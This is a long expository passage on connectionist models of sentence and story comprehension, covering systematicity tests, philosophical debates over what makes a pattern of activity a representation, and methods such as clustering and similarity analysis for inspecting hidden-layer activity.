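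The result is still some evidence that the network generalized. About 31 of the held-out sentences described events that did not appear in training in either voice. The network made seven or eight errors in total, so even if all of them fell among those 31, it got about three-quarters of them right. That is far better than guessing, and a table of memorized sentences would have contained none of these events. McClelland and colleagues call the experiment "but the first step", and note that training used 87.5 per cent of a finite set. A test closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example would train the network on many sentences in which John loves someone but none in which anyone loves John, and then present "The girl loves John".

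McClelland and colleagues disagreed more sharply with another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims, that a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every sentence it appears in. In the Sentence Gestalt model, a word always sends the same weighted input to the first hidden layer. But the hidden units respond nonlinearly, so the effect of this input depends on what other input they receive.

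They see this as an advantage, and give an example from McClelland and Kawamoto's earlier model. That model had learned that dolls are inanimate, but it represented the doll in "The doll moved" as animate, because the subject of such sentences had always been animate in training. This seems a reasonable reading of the sentence, but the same tendency can override what a sentence plainly states, as it partly did with the dainty adult's steak.

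### Sentences with more than one clause

The original queries stop working when a sentence describes two events. In "The monkey that the pirate chased saw the parrot", the query "agent" has two correct answers, because the pirate chased and the monkey saw. Bryant and Miikkulainen solved this by making each query a whole clause with one blank. The answer to "blank, see, parrot" is the monkey, as the one who saw, and the answer to "pirate, chase, blank" is also the monkey, as the one being chased.

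Bryant and Miikkulainen's 310 sentences contained 598 clauses. Each clause has four slots, for agent, action, patient and beneficiary, which gives 2,392 queries. To answer them, the network has to distinguish "that saw the monkey" from "that the monkey saw", and to recognize that "gave the parrot to the captain" and "gave the captain the parrot" describe the same event. They trained it on random selections of 1 to 25 per cent of the sentences, tested it on sentences it had not seen, and report that it became highly reliable after training on a relatively small share. This test is harder than the earlier one, in which the network had trained on seven-eighths of the sentences.

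Some of the queries, however, can be answered without the sentence. A clause about running has neither a patient nor a beneficiary, so the verb in the query determines two of its four answers. With "see" or "chase", the verb determines one of the four, because these verbs never take a beneficiary. Bryant and Miikkulainen expected the network to learn such patterns and suggest that this amounts to learning the verbs' argument structure. They may well be right, but knowledge of verbs in the read-out network is not evidence about what the gestalt holds for a particular sentence. Bryant and Miikkulainen also did not test sentences with more than one level of embedding.

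### Stories that break the usual pattern

A more direct way to test whether a network uses its input is to give it input that contradicts what it has learned to predict. *The Story Gestalt* (St. John, 1991) did this with a version of the model that processes short stories instead of sentences. The network takes in one proposition at a time, such as "Clement paid the bill", and updates a gestalt of 100 units. When queried with a predicate, such as "paid", it has to produce the whole proposition. The stories follow six scripts, including trips to a restaurant, a bar and an airport, and these scripts can produce 28,480 different events.

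The Story Gestalt model could revise its expectations. In one story, Andrew makes a pass at Roxanne in a bar, she kisses or slaps him, and he rubs either lipstick or his cheek. After a polite pass, the average activation was 0.6 for lipstick and 0.2 for cheek. If she then slapped him, the activations changed to 0.2 and 0.5. The activations only roughly matched the true probabilities. Before the network had any information about the pass, lipstick and cheek were equally likely, but their activations were 0.7 and 0.2.

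St. John then trained a network on just two restaurant stories. In the cheap restaurant, which is near, Andrew pays with change and leaves a small tip. In the expensive one, which is far away, he pays with a credit card and leaves a large tip. When St. John tested the network on a story in which Andrew pays with change at an expensive restaurant, it answered that he had paid by credit card.

This happened because, in the two training stories, the word "expensive" predicts the credit card as perfectly as the proposition about the payment does. A network can therefore ignore that proposition and still make no errors in training. St. John calls the link from a piece of information to itself a direct constraint, and the link from one piece of information to another an associative constraint. The associative constraints outweighed the direct one because three other facts about the restaurant all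 predicted a credit card.

He trained a fresh network on the same two stories plus stories set in four other places, where all 16 combinations of the four details occurred. In those places, only the proposition about paying showed how Andrew had paid. This time the network correctly answered that Andrew had paid with change in the expensive restaurant, a combination that had not occurred there in training. The credit card still had some influence. It reduced the activation of "change", and if the story left out the payment, the network filled in the credit card. The influence also spread in the other direction. Given a large tip in an expensive beauty salon and no information about the payment, the network again supplied a credit card.

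St. John's result suggests that whether a network reports what it reads or what usually happens depends heavily on how varied its training is. *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (Puebla, Martin and Doumas, 2019) tested this further with larger sets of stories and two networks. The first was the Story Gestalt model, trained on a million stories. The second was a sequence-to-sequence network with attention, the architecture behind Google's translation system of the time, trained on half a million. It keeps an encoding for each word of the story instead of compressing the story into one pattern. For each word of the answer, it adds up all these encodings, weighted by their relevance.

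Puebla and colleagues changed the stories in three ways. Each time, answering correctly required only filling the roles with what the story stated.

| Change to the story | Example | Story Gestalt model | Network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who never appeared in this script during training | Lois and Albert go to a restaurant | Almost always named the usual characters instead | Slightly better than on ordinary stories |
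| Reversal of a perfect regularity | An expensive restaurant is nearby | Poor | Poorer still |
| Propositions in random order | The tip comes before the decision to go out | Worse than on ordinary stories | Considerably worse than the Story Gestalt model |

Each network fell below chance on at least one of these tests. Puebla and colleagues conclude that neither can perform dynamic binding, the ability to assign any filler to any role as needed while keeping the two independent. A system with this ability would pass all three tests, because it could assign Lois or Anne equally well to the role of the person tipping the waiter.

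The experiments clearly show that these trained networks relied on regularities in the stories, but it is less clear that networks of this kind must do so. St. John's second network handled a combination that broke a perfect regularity, after training in other settings had strengthened the direct constraints. His training also differed from that of Puebla and colleagues in ways that may matter. He asked the network about every proposition so far, while they asked only about the latest one, and he used 20 per cent of the trials to train it to reproduce random single propositions.

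Puebla and colleagues reply that if training covers most objects in most roles, a new combination lies between cases the network already knows, so success shows only that it can interpolate. They apply the same reasoning to the network with attention, which did well with Lois and Albert. Its word vectors came from a separate network trained on a large body of text, where names occur in similar contexts, so "Lois" already resembled "Anne". The disagreement is therefore about whether an ability that depends on varied experience counts as systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned people, who also learn from varied experience, but most readers would have no difficulty with a nearby expensive restaurant even if every other expensive restaurant they knew was far away.

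### Shortcuts in a sentence encoder

The networks described so far learned from small artificial worlds. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examined InferSent, an encoder for ordinary English that represents each sentence as a vector of 4,096 numbers. InferSent was trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The training data contained about 550,000 sentence pairs, and crowdworkers had written the second sentence in each.

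InferSent classified 84.84 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly. A simpler system that averaged the vectors of a sentence's words, and so had no information about their order, got 53.99 per cent. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the difference of about 31 percentage points could come entirely from better use of the individual words, because averaging loses information about them as well as about their order. A network could therefore beat the average without representing who did what to whom.

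Dasgupta and colleagues built a test on which a system cannot score well from the words alone. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman". The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a system that ignores word order must give both the same label. It can get at most one of them right and so cannot score above 50 per cent overall. They generated 14,670 pairs of this type, the same number using "not", and the same number in which the hypothesis contains only the words of the premise, in the same or a different order. They kept the vocabulary close to that of the training data so that unfamiliar words could not explain a failure.

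The pairs with "not" show how this design exposes a shortcut. A network that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will correctly label "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" as a contradiction, but it will give the same label to "The man is not more cheerful than the woman", which follows from the premise. This rule is right exactly half the time on this set, but it could do much better on an ordinary test set if most of the sentences with "not" were contradictions.

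Dasgupta and colleagues found that InferSent did not represent these relations systematically and instead relied on heuristics like these. They traced the heuristics to unintended regularities in the training data, which let simple rules explain many of the labels. When they added suitable examples to the training data, the encoder could learn abstract rules and apply them in new contexts in some circumstances. It still made some errors that they compare to belief bias, the human tendency to let the content of an argument interfere with judging its logic. As with the restaurant stories, the failure depended at least partly on what the training data required the encoder to learn.

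All these networks are much smaller than current large language models and learned from far less varied text, so current models may have different error rates. A high score is hard to interpret for a model of any size, because the model can answer correctly by a shortcut if the test allows it.

### What the answers establish

In the Sentence Gestalt model, the read-out network receives information about the sentence only through the gestalt, so if two sentences get different answers to the same query, their gestalts must differ. Suppose the network correctly names the giver in both "The busdriver was given the rose by the teacher" and "The teacher was given the rose by the busdriver". The two sentences contain the same words, so the gestalt must contain something about their arrangement, and the read-out network must use it. This argument does not apply in the same way to the network with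 attention, because its answers can draw on a separate encoding of every word.

Nor does the argument show that the gestalt contains the spoon after "The teacher ate the soup", since the read-out network could supply it.

Even when information must be in the gestalt, the answers do not determine how it is encoded. For example, a gestalt unit with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 2 to a unit in the read-out network contributes 1.8 to that unit's input. Reversing the signs of the gestalt unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation to 0.1, because f(−x) = 1 − f(x) for the logistic function. If its outgoing weight becomes −2 and the receiving unit's bias rises by 2, the two together contribute −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, as before. If the gestalt unit's other outgoing connections are adjusted in the same way and its starting activation is 1 instead of 0, every answer stays the same. Any selection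 of the 100 gestalt units can be changed like this, so 2^100, or about 10^30, different codes give identical answers.

Those codes differ only in which way round each unit works, but others could differ more substantially. One network might have a group of units that represents the agent in the same way whoever it is, while another might have unrelated patterns for "teacher as agent" and "busdriver as agent". Both could answer all the training queries correctly. They would probably differ on new combinations, so a well-designed generalization test can count against one kind of code. However, many codes would remain compatible with any finite set of answers.

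Wrong answers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Story Gestalt model answered "credit card" although Andrew had paid with change, and two different failures could have produced this answer. The gestalt might have lost the information about the change, or the information might still have been decodable from the gestalt while the read-out network gave more weight to the expensive restaurant.

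## What would make a pattern of activity stand for something

The Story Gestalt model answered "credit card" although Andrew had paid with change, but its gestalt may still have contained the information about the change. Whether the gestalt represented the change, or only carried a trace of it that the network did not use, depends on what makes a pattern stand for something. Modellers and philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1980s.

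The sentence "The adult ate the steak with daintiness" makes a good test case for their views. After "steak", the Sentence Gestalt model answers the query "agent" by favouring the busdriver, although the last phrase will show that the agent is the teacher. Does the gestalt represent the agent as the busdriver at that point?

### Enough information for the task

McClelland and colleagues ask only that a representation support the tasks required of it, and deny that it has to display its information in structured form. One of their reasons is that sentences imply things they don't mention. After "The boy spread the jelly on the bread", a speaker can continue with "The knife was covered with poison", and the listener understands that whoever eats the sandwich is in danger. If a representation consists of the meanings of the sentence's parts, the theorist has to build the knife into the meaning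 of "spread" or add it by a later inference. But people sometimes spread jelly without a knife, and it isn't obvious where the later inferences should stop.

Another reason is that a sentence can have many readings. A system that writes out structured descriptions must either keep one for every combination of word meanings and roles or choose one early and backtrack if it is wrong. The gestalt avoids this choice because its graded activations can leave several readings open in one pattern.

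The gestalt in the test case meets this standard, because leaning towards the busdriver is the best answer available after "steak". It would be inadequate if the last phrase could not change the answer.

This standard applies to the gestalt and the read-out network together, which is its weakness. If each sentence had its own random pattern, a read-out network could still learn to look up the answers, even though no part of any pattern would stand for the agent. Tests on new sentences can rule out such a lookup table, but they don't show how the pattern is organized.

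### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

McClelland and colleagues cite the philosopher Tim van Gelder for the idea that a representation need not display its parts. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, agrees with the classical view that a system needs more than a label for each sentence, since a single letter standing for a whole sentence would be almost no help in deciding how to process that sentence. But he distinguishes two ways of building a complex representation from parts.

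In a concatenative code, every instance of a complex expression contains an instance of each of its parts. The formula "(P&Q)" contains a "P" and a "Q", and written English and programming languages work in much the same way. A functionally compositional code only requires general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

Van Gelder's example of a merely functional code is Kurt Gödel's method of turning logical formulas into numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Anyone can recover the parts, because 1944 can be divided evenly by 2 three times and the result by 3 five times. The code also preserves order, since "P not" would become 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. Yet the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, and van Gelder points out that no part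 of it has the flat top found on every 5.

Some neural networks use codes of this type. Jordan Pollack trained a network to store a sequence as one pattern over its hidden units and to recover the elements in the right order. Careful analysis of the patterns found nothing that could count as an instance of any individual element. Van Gelder sums this up as "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

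The sentence gestalt could plausibly be a functional code, since the first half of the network builds it from phrases and the read-out network recovers role–filler pairs from it. However, van Gelder requires the recovery procedure to be general, and high accuracy on familiar sentences does not establish that it is. The Story Gestalt model's failures with unfamiliar characters are evidence that its recovery procedure is not general.

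In the test case, the read-out network returns the busdriver, who is part of neither the sentence, which uses the word "adult", nor the event, whose agent is the teacher. The distinction between the two codes is about how a representation can have parts, and it doesn't determine what a recovered part stands for when the answer is wrong.

### Whether an absent part can cause anything

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to functional codes in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990 and reprinted as Fodor and McLaughlin (1991). They criticized Paul Smolensky's tensor product, a distributed code for sentences. They argued that if a network's processes do not respond to the parts of its representations, the network cannot explain systematicity, and that if they do, it is only a way of implementing a classical system.

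When tensor products are added together, their parts are no longer visible in the sum. For example, let the pattern for "agent" be (1, 1), "patient" (1, −1), John (2, 1) and the girl (1, 3). Multiplying John's pattern by each number in the agent pattern represents him as the agent and gives (2, 1, 2, 1). Multiplying the girl's pattern by each number in the patient pattern gives (1, 3, −1, −3). The sum of the two results is (3, 4, 1, −2), which represents "John loves the girl" if we leave out the verb. "The girl loves John" gives a different sum, (3, 4, −1, 2).

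John's pattern, (2, 1), does not appear in (3, 4, 1, −2), but it is easy to recover by averaging. The first and third numbers average 2, and the second and fourth average 1.

Fodor and McLaughlin object that a part such as "John" is not actually present in the pattern. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is "tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that every instance of the whole includes an instance of the part. They argue that an absent part cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it. Applied to the test case, their objection is that the gestalt's 100 activations produce the network's answer, and that "busdriver" has no part in producing it because it is only recoverable from those activations.

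Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, replies that constituents determine the mathematical properties of the whole pattern, and that these properties determine what the network does next. In the example, suppose a unit's input is half the first number plus half the third. With John as agent, the input is 2. If Bill, with the pattern (0, 1), replaces John, the sum becomes (1, 4, −1, −2) and the input falls to 0. The patient doesn't affect this unit, because the patient's contributions to the first and third numbers cancel. Changing the agent therefore has the same effect whoever the patient is, although neither agent's pattern appears in the sum.

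Hadley adds that classical constituents also cannot affect anything until an algorithm identifies them. This seems right, but his reply depends on the network having connections that can detect the relevant property. An ordinary unit, which adds up weighted inputs, could not respond to the 5 encoded in 1944. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection therefore still applies when the network lacks the procedure needed to recover the parts.

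They also argue that a classical architecture guarantees systematicity, while a network only permits it. They say Smolensky could wire a network that can represent "John loves the girl" if and only if it can represent "The girl loves John", but he could just as well wire one that pairs the first sentence with *The Last of the Mohicans* instead. Hadley answers that symbols for John, the girl and loving don't guarantee systematicity either without a process that recombines them, and that evolution could have produced such processes in either kind of system. He also doubts that systematicity is a law of nature, because children show only part of it early in learning a language.

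In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument proves too much. If it held for all networks, it would rule out structured representations even in a network that implements an ordinary symbol-processing computer, and they accept that such a network can have them. He thinks they went wrong by treating a distributed pattern as a single unit spread over several. Unlike a single unit, a distributed pattern for John can change depending on whether he loves or is loved.

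Chalmers also reports that a network turned its representations of active sentences into representations of passive ones. Hadley describes a single set of weights that handled new sentences the same way as familiar ones. This is more direct evidence against the causal objection than the arithmetic above, because the operation had to respect who did what. McLaughlin replied that real passives involve more than reordering, such as changes to verb endings. That is true, but the original examples of systematicity, like "John loves the girl", only required reordering.

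Aydede thinks much of this dispute is about what to call "classical". Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system as one whose representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and whose operations are sensitive to that structure. Neither condition requires concatenation, so Aydede would count a network that met both without it as a new kind of classical system. The remaining question is whether a network can process structure without explicit parts, which Aydede regarded as open in 1997. A philosophy talk at the Australian National University presented the hypothesis that language models do this by binding fillers to roles approximately, through attention, the mechanism that lets each token's vector draw on the others.

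### Information, use and error

Another tradition focuses on what connects a state to the thing it stands for, rather than on constituents. The simplest answer is that the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this idea with probes, the classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activity. If representing something means carrying information about it, a successful probe is evidence of representation.

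The philosopher William Ramsey doubts that correlation alone makes something a representation. Smoke correlates with fire whether or not anyone notices it, and every hidden unit in a network correlates with something in the input. If correlation were enough, calling a unit's activity a representation would mean only that the input affects it.

Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) therefore sets stricter criteria. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the first two are that a pattern of activity must carry information about a property and that the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property, because she thinks representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails.

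The gestalt in the test case easily satisfies the information criterion. The word "steak" raises the probability that the agent is the busdriver from one-half to seven-eighths. If the gestalt has kept everything relevant, it carries about 0.46 bits of information about the agent, averaged over all such sentences. When the agent is the teacher, the same pattern is misleading, because it lowers the probability of the right answer from one-half to one-eighth.

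Fred Dretske, a philosopher in the informational tradition, used a stricter notion of information, on which a state can carry the information that the busdriver is the agent only if the busdriver is the agent. When the teacher is the one eating, the gestalt does not carry this information in Dretske's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that if representing something always required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

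The use criterion is harder to apply than it looks. The read-out network must be using something in the gestalt when it answers "busdriver". But the gestalt might represent only an adult eating steak, and the read-out network might add the busdriver, just as it might add the spoon for soup. Such a gestalt would carry the same information about the agent, and the network would use it to give the same answer. To test whether the gestalt itself represents the busdriver, an experimenter could change the gestalt and see whether the answer about the agent can change while the answer about the food stays the same.

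Whether the gestalt misrepresents the agent depends on what we take it to stand for. It is wrong if it means "the agent is the busdriver" but right if it means "the agent is probably the busdriver", and the second interpretation fits better with the designers' reading of activations as probabilities. The weakened activation of steak after "with daintiness" is more clearly an error, because the sentence leaves no doubt about the food. Even then, the error could come from the gestalt or from the read-out network.

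*Representation in large language models* rejects misrepresentation as a criterion because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. In the test case, a misleading gestalt explains a wrong answer only when combined with an account of how the read-out network uses it. The paper also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which may suit a particular application but not a general theory.

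Ramsey's doubt is harder to answer. The gestalt resembles a record, since it preserves information about words that are no longer in the input and the read-out network uses it to answer different questions. But a sceptic can explain why the output favours the busdriver entirely from the weights and from how often he ate steak in the training examples. To answer the sceptic, one would have to show that treating the pattern as standing for the agent predicts something that a list of correlations does not, such as how the network will handle that agent in a new sentence.

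### From features to propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to recover a system's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bus driver ate the steak, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as belief, desire, intention or supposition. Some attitudes are occurrent, or active at the moment, while others are dispositional, like the beliefs a person still has when asleep. He reasons that people understand and predict one another through such attitudes and will probably need them to understand AI systems too.

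Propositions are harder to recover than features, partly because there are so many more of them. The systematicity experiment by McClelland and colleagues used ten people and ten actions, which gives 20 features but 1,000 possible propositions. Nobody could train a separate reader for every proposition that a realistic vocabulary can express. Recovering a list of features isn't enough either, because reading a proposition involves the same binding problem as representing it in the network. Detecting the teacher, the busdriver and kissing doesn't establish who kissed whom.

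It is also hard to say what attitude, if any, the network has toward what it represents. In the test case, the sentence never stated that the busdriver ate the steak, and the network inferred it with some uncertainty, so "suspects" would describe its attitude better than "believes". But the Sentence Gestalt model uses its gestalt only to answer queries about an event, so its behaviour can't show whether it believes something or only supposes it. Language models provide more evidence, because they can treat the same proposition as true within a story and as false when answering a factual question.

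### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

| Position | Evidence it would accept |
|---|---|
| McClelland and colleagues: sufficient for the task | Correct answers to many kinds of query, including queries about new sentences |
| Van Gelder: recoverable parts | A general procedure that recovers the fillers and their roles from the pattern |
| Fodor and McLaughlin: parts actually present | An instance of each constituent in every pattern built from it, and processes that respond to it |
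| Harding: information, use and possible error | A correlation with the property, proof that the system uses it, and identifiable cases of misrepresentation |
| Ramsey: more than correlation | A role in the system that we cannot describe equally well as a chain of causes |
| *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: attitudes | The whole proposition, together with a way to tell belief from other attitudes |

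Some of these differences would disappear if everyone agreed on terms. Suppose researchers found one fixed change to the gestalt that turned the answer "busdriver" into "teacher" in every sentence without changing the other answers. Van Gelder could call this a recoverable constituent that has effects. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that a property with the same effect in every sentence is a constituent that was present all along. Van Gelder's definition allows this reply, because any "part or feature" of a pattern can be an instance of the constituent if it meets the criteria.

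Fodor and McLaughlin's objection implies that a network whose representations lack explicit parts cannot reliably track who did what in new combinations. Chalmers and van Gelder see no barrier in principle, although van Gelder conceded in 1989 that researchers had "scarcely begun" to build the necessary processes and that these might prove infeasible for the full range of human thought. Experiments can decide between these expectations without settling what to call the resulting code.

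The positions also differ on whether unused information counts as represented. If a probe could recover Andrew's change from the story gestalt but the change had no effect on any answer, the gestalt would represent the change under a purely informational theory but not under Harding's use criterion.

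## Looking at the patterns: units, clusters and directions

The most direct way to find out what a gestalt contains is to look at its activations. McClelland and colleagues did this for "The adult ate the steak with daintiness", displaying the activations of some gestalt units after each of the four phrases, alongside the network's answers at that point. Many units had intermediate activations, and several seemed only partly correlated with any one answer. The researchers concluded that the code is distributed and coarse, meaning that each unit responds to a broad range of things and several units together determine each answer.

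One sentence with four phrases is not much evidence for this. The intermediate activations could occur in any code, because the adult's identity is uncertain until the last phrase. Even a unit devoted to the busdriver should be about half active after "The adult". The partial correlations are better evidence, since a devoted unit's activation should rise and fall with the answer. But a unit that matches none of the displayed answers might still match one that isn't in the figure.

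### Why a unit need not have a meaning

Suppose a gestalt has just two units. Unit a is 1 if the agent is male and 0 if female. Unit b is 1 if the event involves food and 0 if it doesn't. We could replace them with two mixtures, c = (a + b)/2 and d = (1 + a − b)/2.

| Event | a (male agent) | b (food) | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The busdriver eats steak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The busdriver kisses the teacher | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
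| The teacher eats soup | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The teacher kisses the busdriver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unit c has the same activation when the busdriver kisses the teacher as when the teacher eats soup, although the agent's sex and the presence of food both differ. If the four events are equally common, its correlation with each property is 0.71, so it looks much like the partly correlated units in the real gestalt. The new code still holds all the information in a and b, because a = c + d − 0.5 and b = c − d + 0.5.

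The rest of the network can compensate for the change. A unit in the read-out network that used to receive 3a − b gets the same total from 2c + 4d − 2 if its weights change from 3 and −1 to 2 and 4 and its bias falls by 2. When the busdriver kisses the teacher, for example, the old total is 3 − 0 = 3 and the new one is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. The same kind of adjustment works for every unit that receives input from the gestalt, so both versions of the network give the same answers, even though the two units have plain meanings only in the original version.

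The first half of the network also has to produce the new code, and the logistic function limits which codes it can produce exactly. Suppose units a and b receive totals of 5 or −5, which give activations of about 0.99 and 0.01. A new unit that receives the average of the two totals will have the right activation for c in all four events. But if the agent is certainly male and the food is uncertain, the totals are 5 and 0 and the activations are 0.99 and 0.5. Unit c should then be at their average, about 0.75, but the logistic function of the average total, 2.5, is 0.92. The network can therefore only approximate this recoding, unless its earlier hidden units happen to supply a better total. It can, however, reverse a unit or swap two units exactly.

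There is therefore some reason to look at individual units, and some networks do have readable ones, such as the generation unit in Hinton's family-tree network. But nothing in the Sentence Gestalt model's training procedure favours units that a person could name.

### Grouping patterns by distance

Comparing whole patterns avoids part of this problem. The usual distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their activations. In the code with units a and b, the four events lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. In the code with c and d, every distance is 0.71 times as long, so the events still form a square. An analysis that uses only relative distances gives the same result for both codes.

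Hierarchical clustering turns a table of distances into a tree. Here are some invented distances between four verbs:

| | ate | drank | stirred | kissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ate | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| drank | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| stirred | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| kissed | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The procedure first joins the closest pair, "ate" and "drank", at a distance of 2. It then treats them as one item, whose distance from "stirred" is the average of 5 and 4, or 4.5. This is now the smallest distance in the table, so "stirred" joins next. "Kissed" joins last, at the average of 8, 9 and 7, which is 8. Other versions use the distance to the nearest or farthest member of a group instead of the average, and can produce a different tree.

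The tree leaves out some of the information in the table. It no longer shows that "stirred" is closer to "drank" than to "ate", and it gives each item only one position, even if the item resembles two unrelated groups. The procedure produces a tree from any table, even one of distances between random patterns, so the groups prove little unless they match something the experimenter did not put in.

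St. John and McClelland applied this method to the Sentence Gestalt model's input weights rather than its gestalts. They called the weights from a word's input unit to the first hidden layer the word's constraint vector, and clustered these vectors separately for unambiguous verbs and nouns. Since the input code is local, any groups in the weights must come from training.

The verbs grouped by the kind of event they describe. "Ate", "drank" and "consumed" formed one group and "stirred" and "spread" another, and both belonged to a larger group of verbs for what people do with food. "Kissed", "hit" and "shot" formed a third group. All three occur in passive sentences and can have a living thing as the patient. (McClelland and colleagues list "kicked" instead of "shot", but the training program has a passive frame for "shot" and none for "kicked".) "Gave", the only verb with a recipient, was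 separate from the rest.

The nouns were grouped both by kind and by shared situation. All the people grouped together, and "dog" was very close to "Spot", but "ice cream" was grouped with "park" and "jelly" with "knife". In the training world, people always eat ice cream in the park and always spread jelly with a knife. McClelland and colleagues add that nothing else ever happens in the park, which cannot be quite right, since the busdriver also hits balls there. Their explanation is that the weights record the situations a noun belongs to more than its own meaning. This makes sense given the training queries, since "ice cream" and "park" are evidence for much the same event.

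This analysis covers only what each word contributes, so it cannot show how the network represents a whole sentence. "The busdriver kissed the teacher" and "The teacher kissed the busdriver" use the same three constraint vectors, so any difference in how the network represents them arises later, in the hidden units.

### Paths through the hidden layer

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, clustered the hidden activity itself. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. Like the Sentence Gestalt model, it copied its hidden layer after each step and used the copy as input at the next step. Each of the 29 words in its vocabulary had its own input unit, and the input did not label any words as nouns.

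Elman averaged the hidden activity over occurrences of each word and clustered the averages. The resulting tree divided first into nouns and verbs. The verbs then divided by whether they needed an object, and the nouns into living and non-living things, with people separate from animals. These distinctions helped the network because they determine which words can come next. When Elman clustered individual occurrences instead of averages, occurrences of the same word stayed together but differed by context.

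To show how activity changes during a sentence, which a tree does not, Elman's *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991) used principal component analysis. The method finds the direction in which a set of patterns varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the hidden activity after each word along one or two of these directions shows the path it takes over the sentence.

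The sentences in this experiment had relative clauses, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy". To predict "chases" instead of "chase", the network has to retain the information that the main subject is singular while it processes a clause with a plural subject. The paths for singular and plural main subjects were separate along the second principal component. The paths for relative clauses had roughly the same shape as those for main clauses but were shifted, which suggests that the network processed both kinds of clause in the same way while keeping track of where each clause belonged. The constraint vectors could not have revealed these facts about the state of a sentence in progress.

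### Comparing networks by their similarities

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a pattern's content depends on its position among the other patterns a network can have. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say that two networks represent the same content, since their units may differ in number and in what they respond to. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered them in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They gave several networks the same stimuli, listed the distances between all pairs of hidden patterns in each network, and calculated the correlation between the lists. The two codes in the earlier example would have a correlation of exactly 1, although none of their units match.

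Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours from several input encodings. The distances between activation patterns in one network correlated strongly with the corresponding distances in another, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units. This is good evidence that networks with different encodings and sizes can learn similar arrangements of patterns. The method measures that similarity by the correlation between distances.

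The arrangement alone does not determine what the patterns stand for. If the square of four events is flipped over one of its diagonals, all the distances stay the same, but the busdriver kissing the teacher changes places with the teacher eating soup, and the dimension that stood for the agent's sex now stands for food. Similarly, Hinton's two family trees have the same shape, so a network trained only on the English family could have exactly the same distances as one trained only on the Italian family. To tell which network represents Colin, an experimenter has to know which inputs produce each pattern or which answers follow from it. Laakso and Cottrell's method relies on this knowledge when it matches the patterns by stimulus.

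### Features that dominate the activity

Distances also depend on how strongly a network encodes each property, which can differ greatly from how much the property matters to its answers. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a small feedforward network had to classify the same row of on-or-off inputs in two independent ways. One classification was easy, requiring only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other depended on a highly nonlinear combination of them. The network learned both and made no errors on new inputs.

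They then examined the last hidden layer, where both properties have to be recoverable in the same way, by a simple weighted sum. But the easy property accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activity and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Most units responded to the easy property. Even the units that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one.

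A tenfold difference in variance strongly affects the methods described so far, because each property contributes to the average squared distance between patterns in proportion to its variance. Two inputs that differ only in the hard property will usually be close together, and a cluster tree will tend to divide by the easy property first. In this experiment, the first few principal components showed clear groups for the easy property and almost no organization by the hard one. An experimenter who looked only at these components could conclude that the network did not represent the hard property, although half of its output depended on it.

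Comparisons between networks go wrong in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which, like Laakso and Cottrell's method, compares patterns of similarity instead of individual units. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

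The order of learning explains part of this bias. Networks tend to learn simple properties first, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters trained the hard property first. Properties that are more common in the training data have a similar advantage. Another cause is that there are more ways to compute a nonlinear property. Take the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Code 1: "only the first", "only the second" | Code 2: "at least one", "both" |
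|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both codes always give the right answer, the first if the output adds its two units and the second if the output subtracts the second unit from the first. But the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 have identical patterns in the first code and the most distant patterns in the second. No recoding can turn the first code into the second, because the first no longer distinguishes these two inputs.

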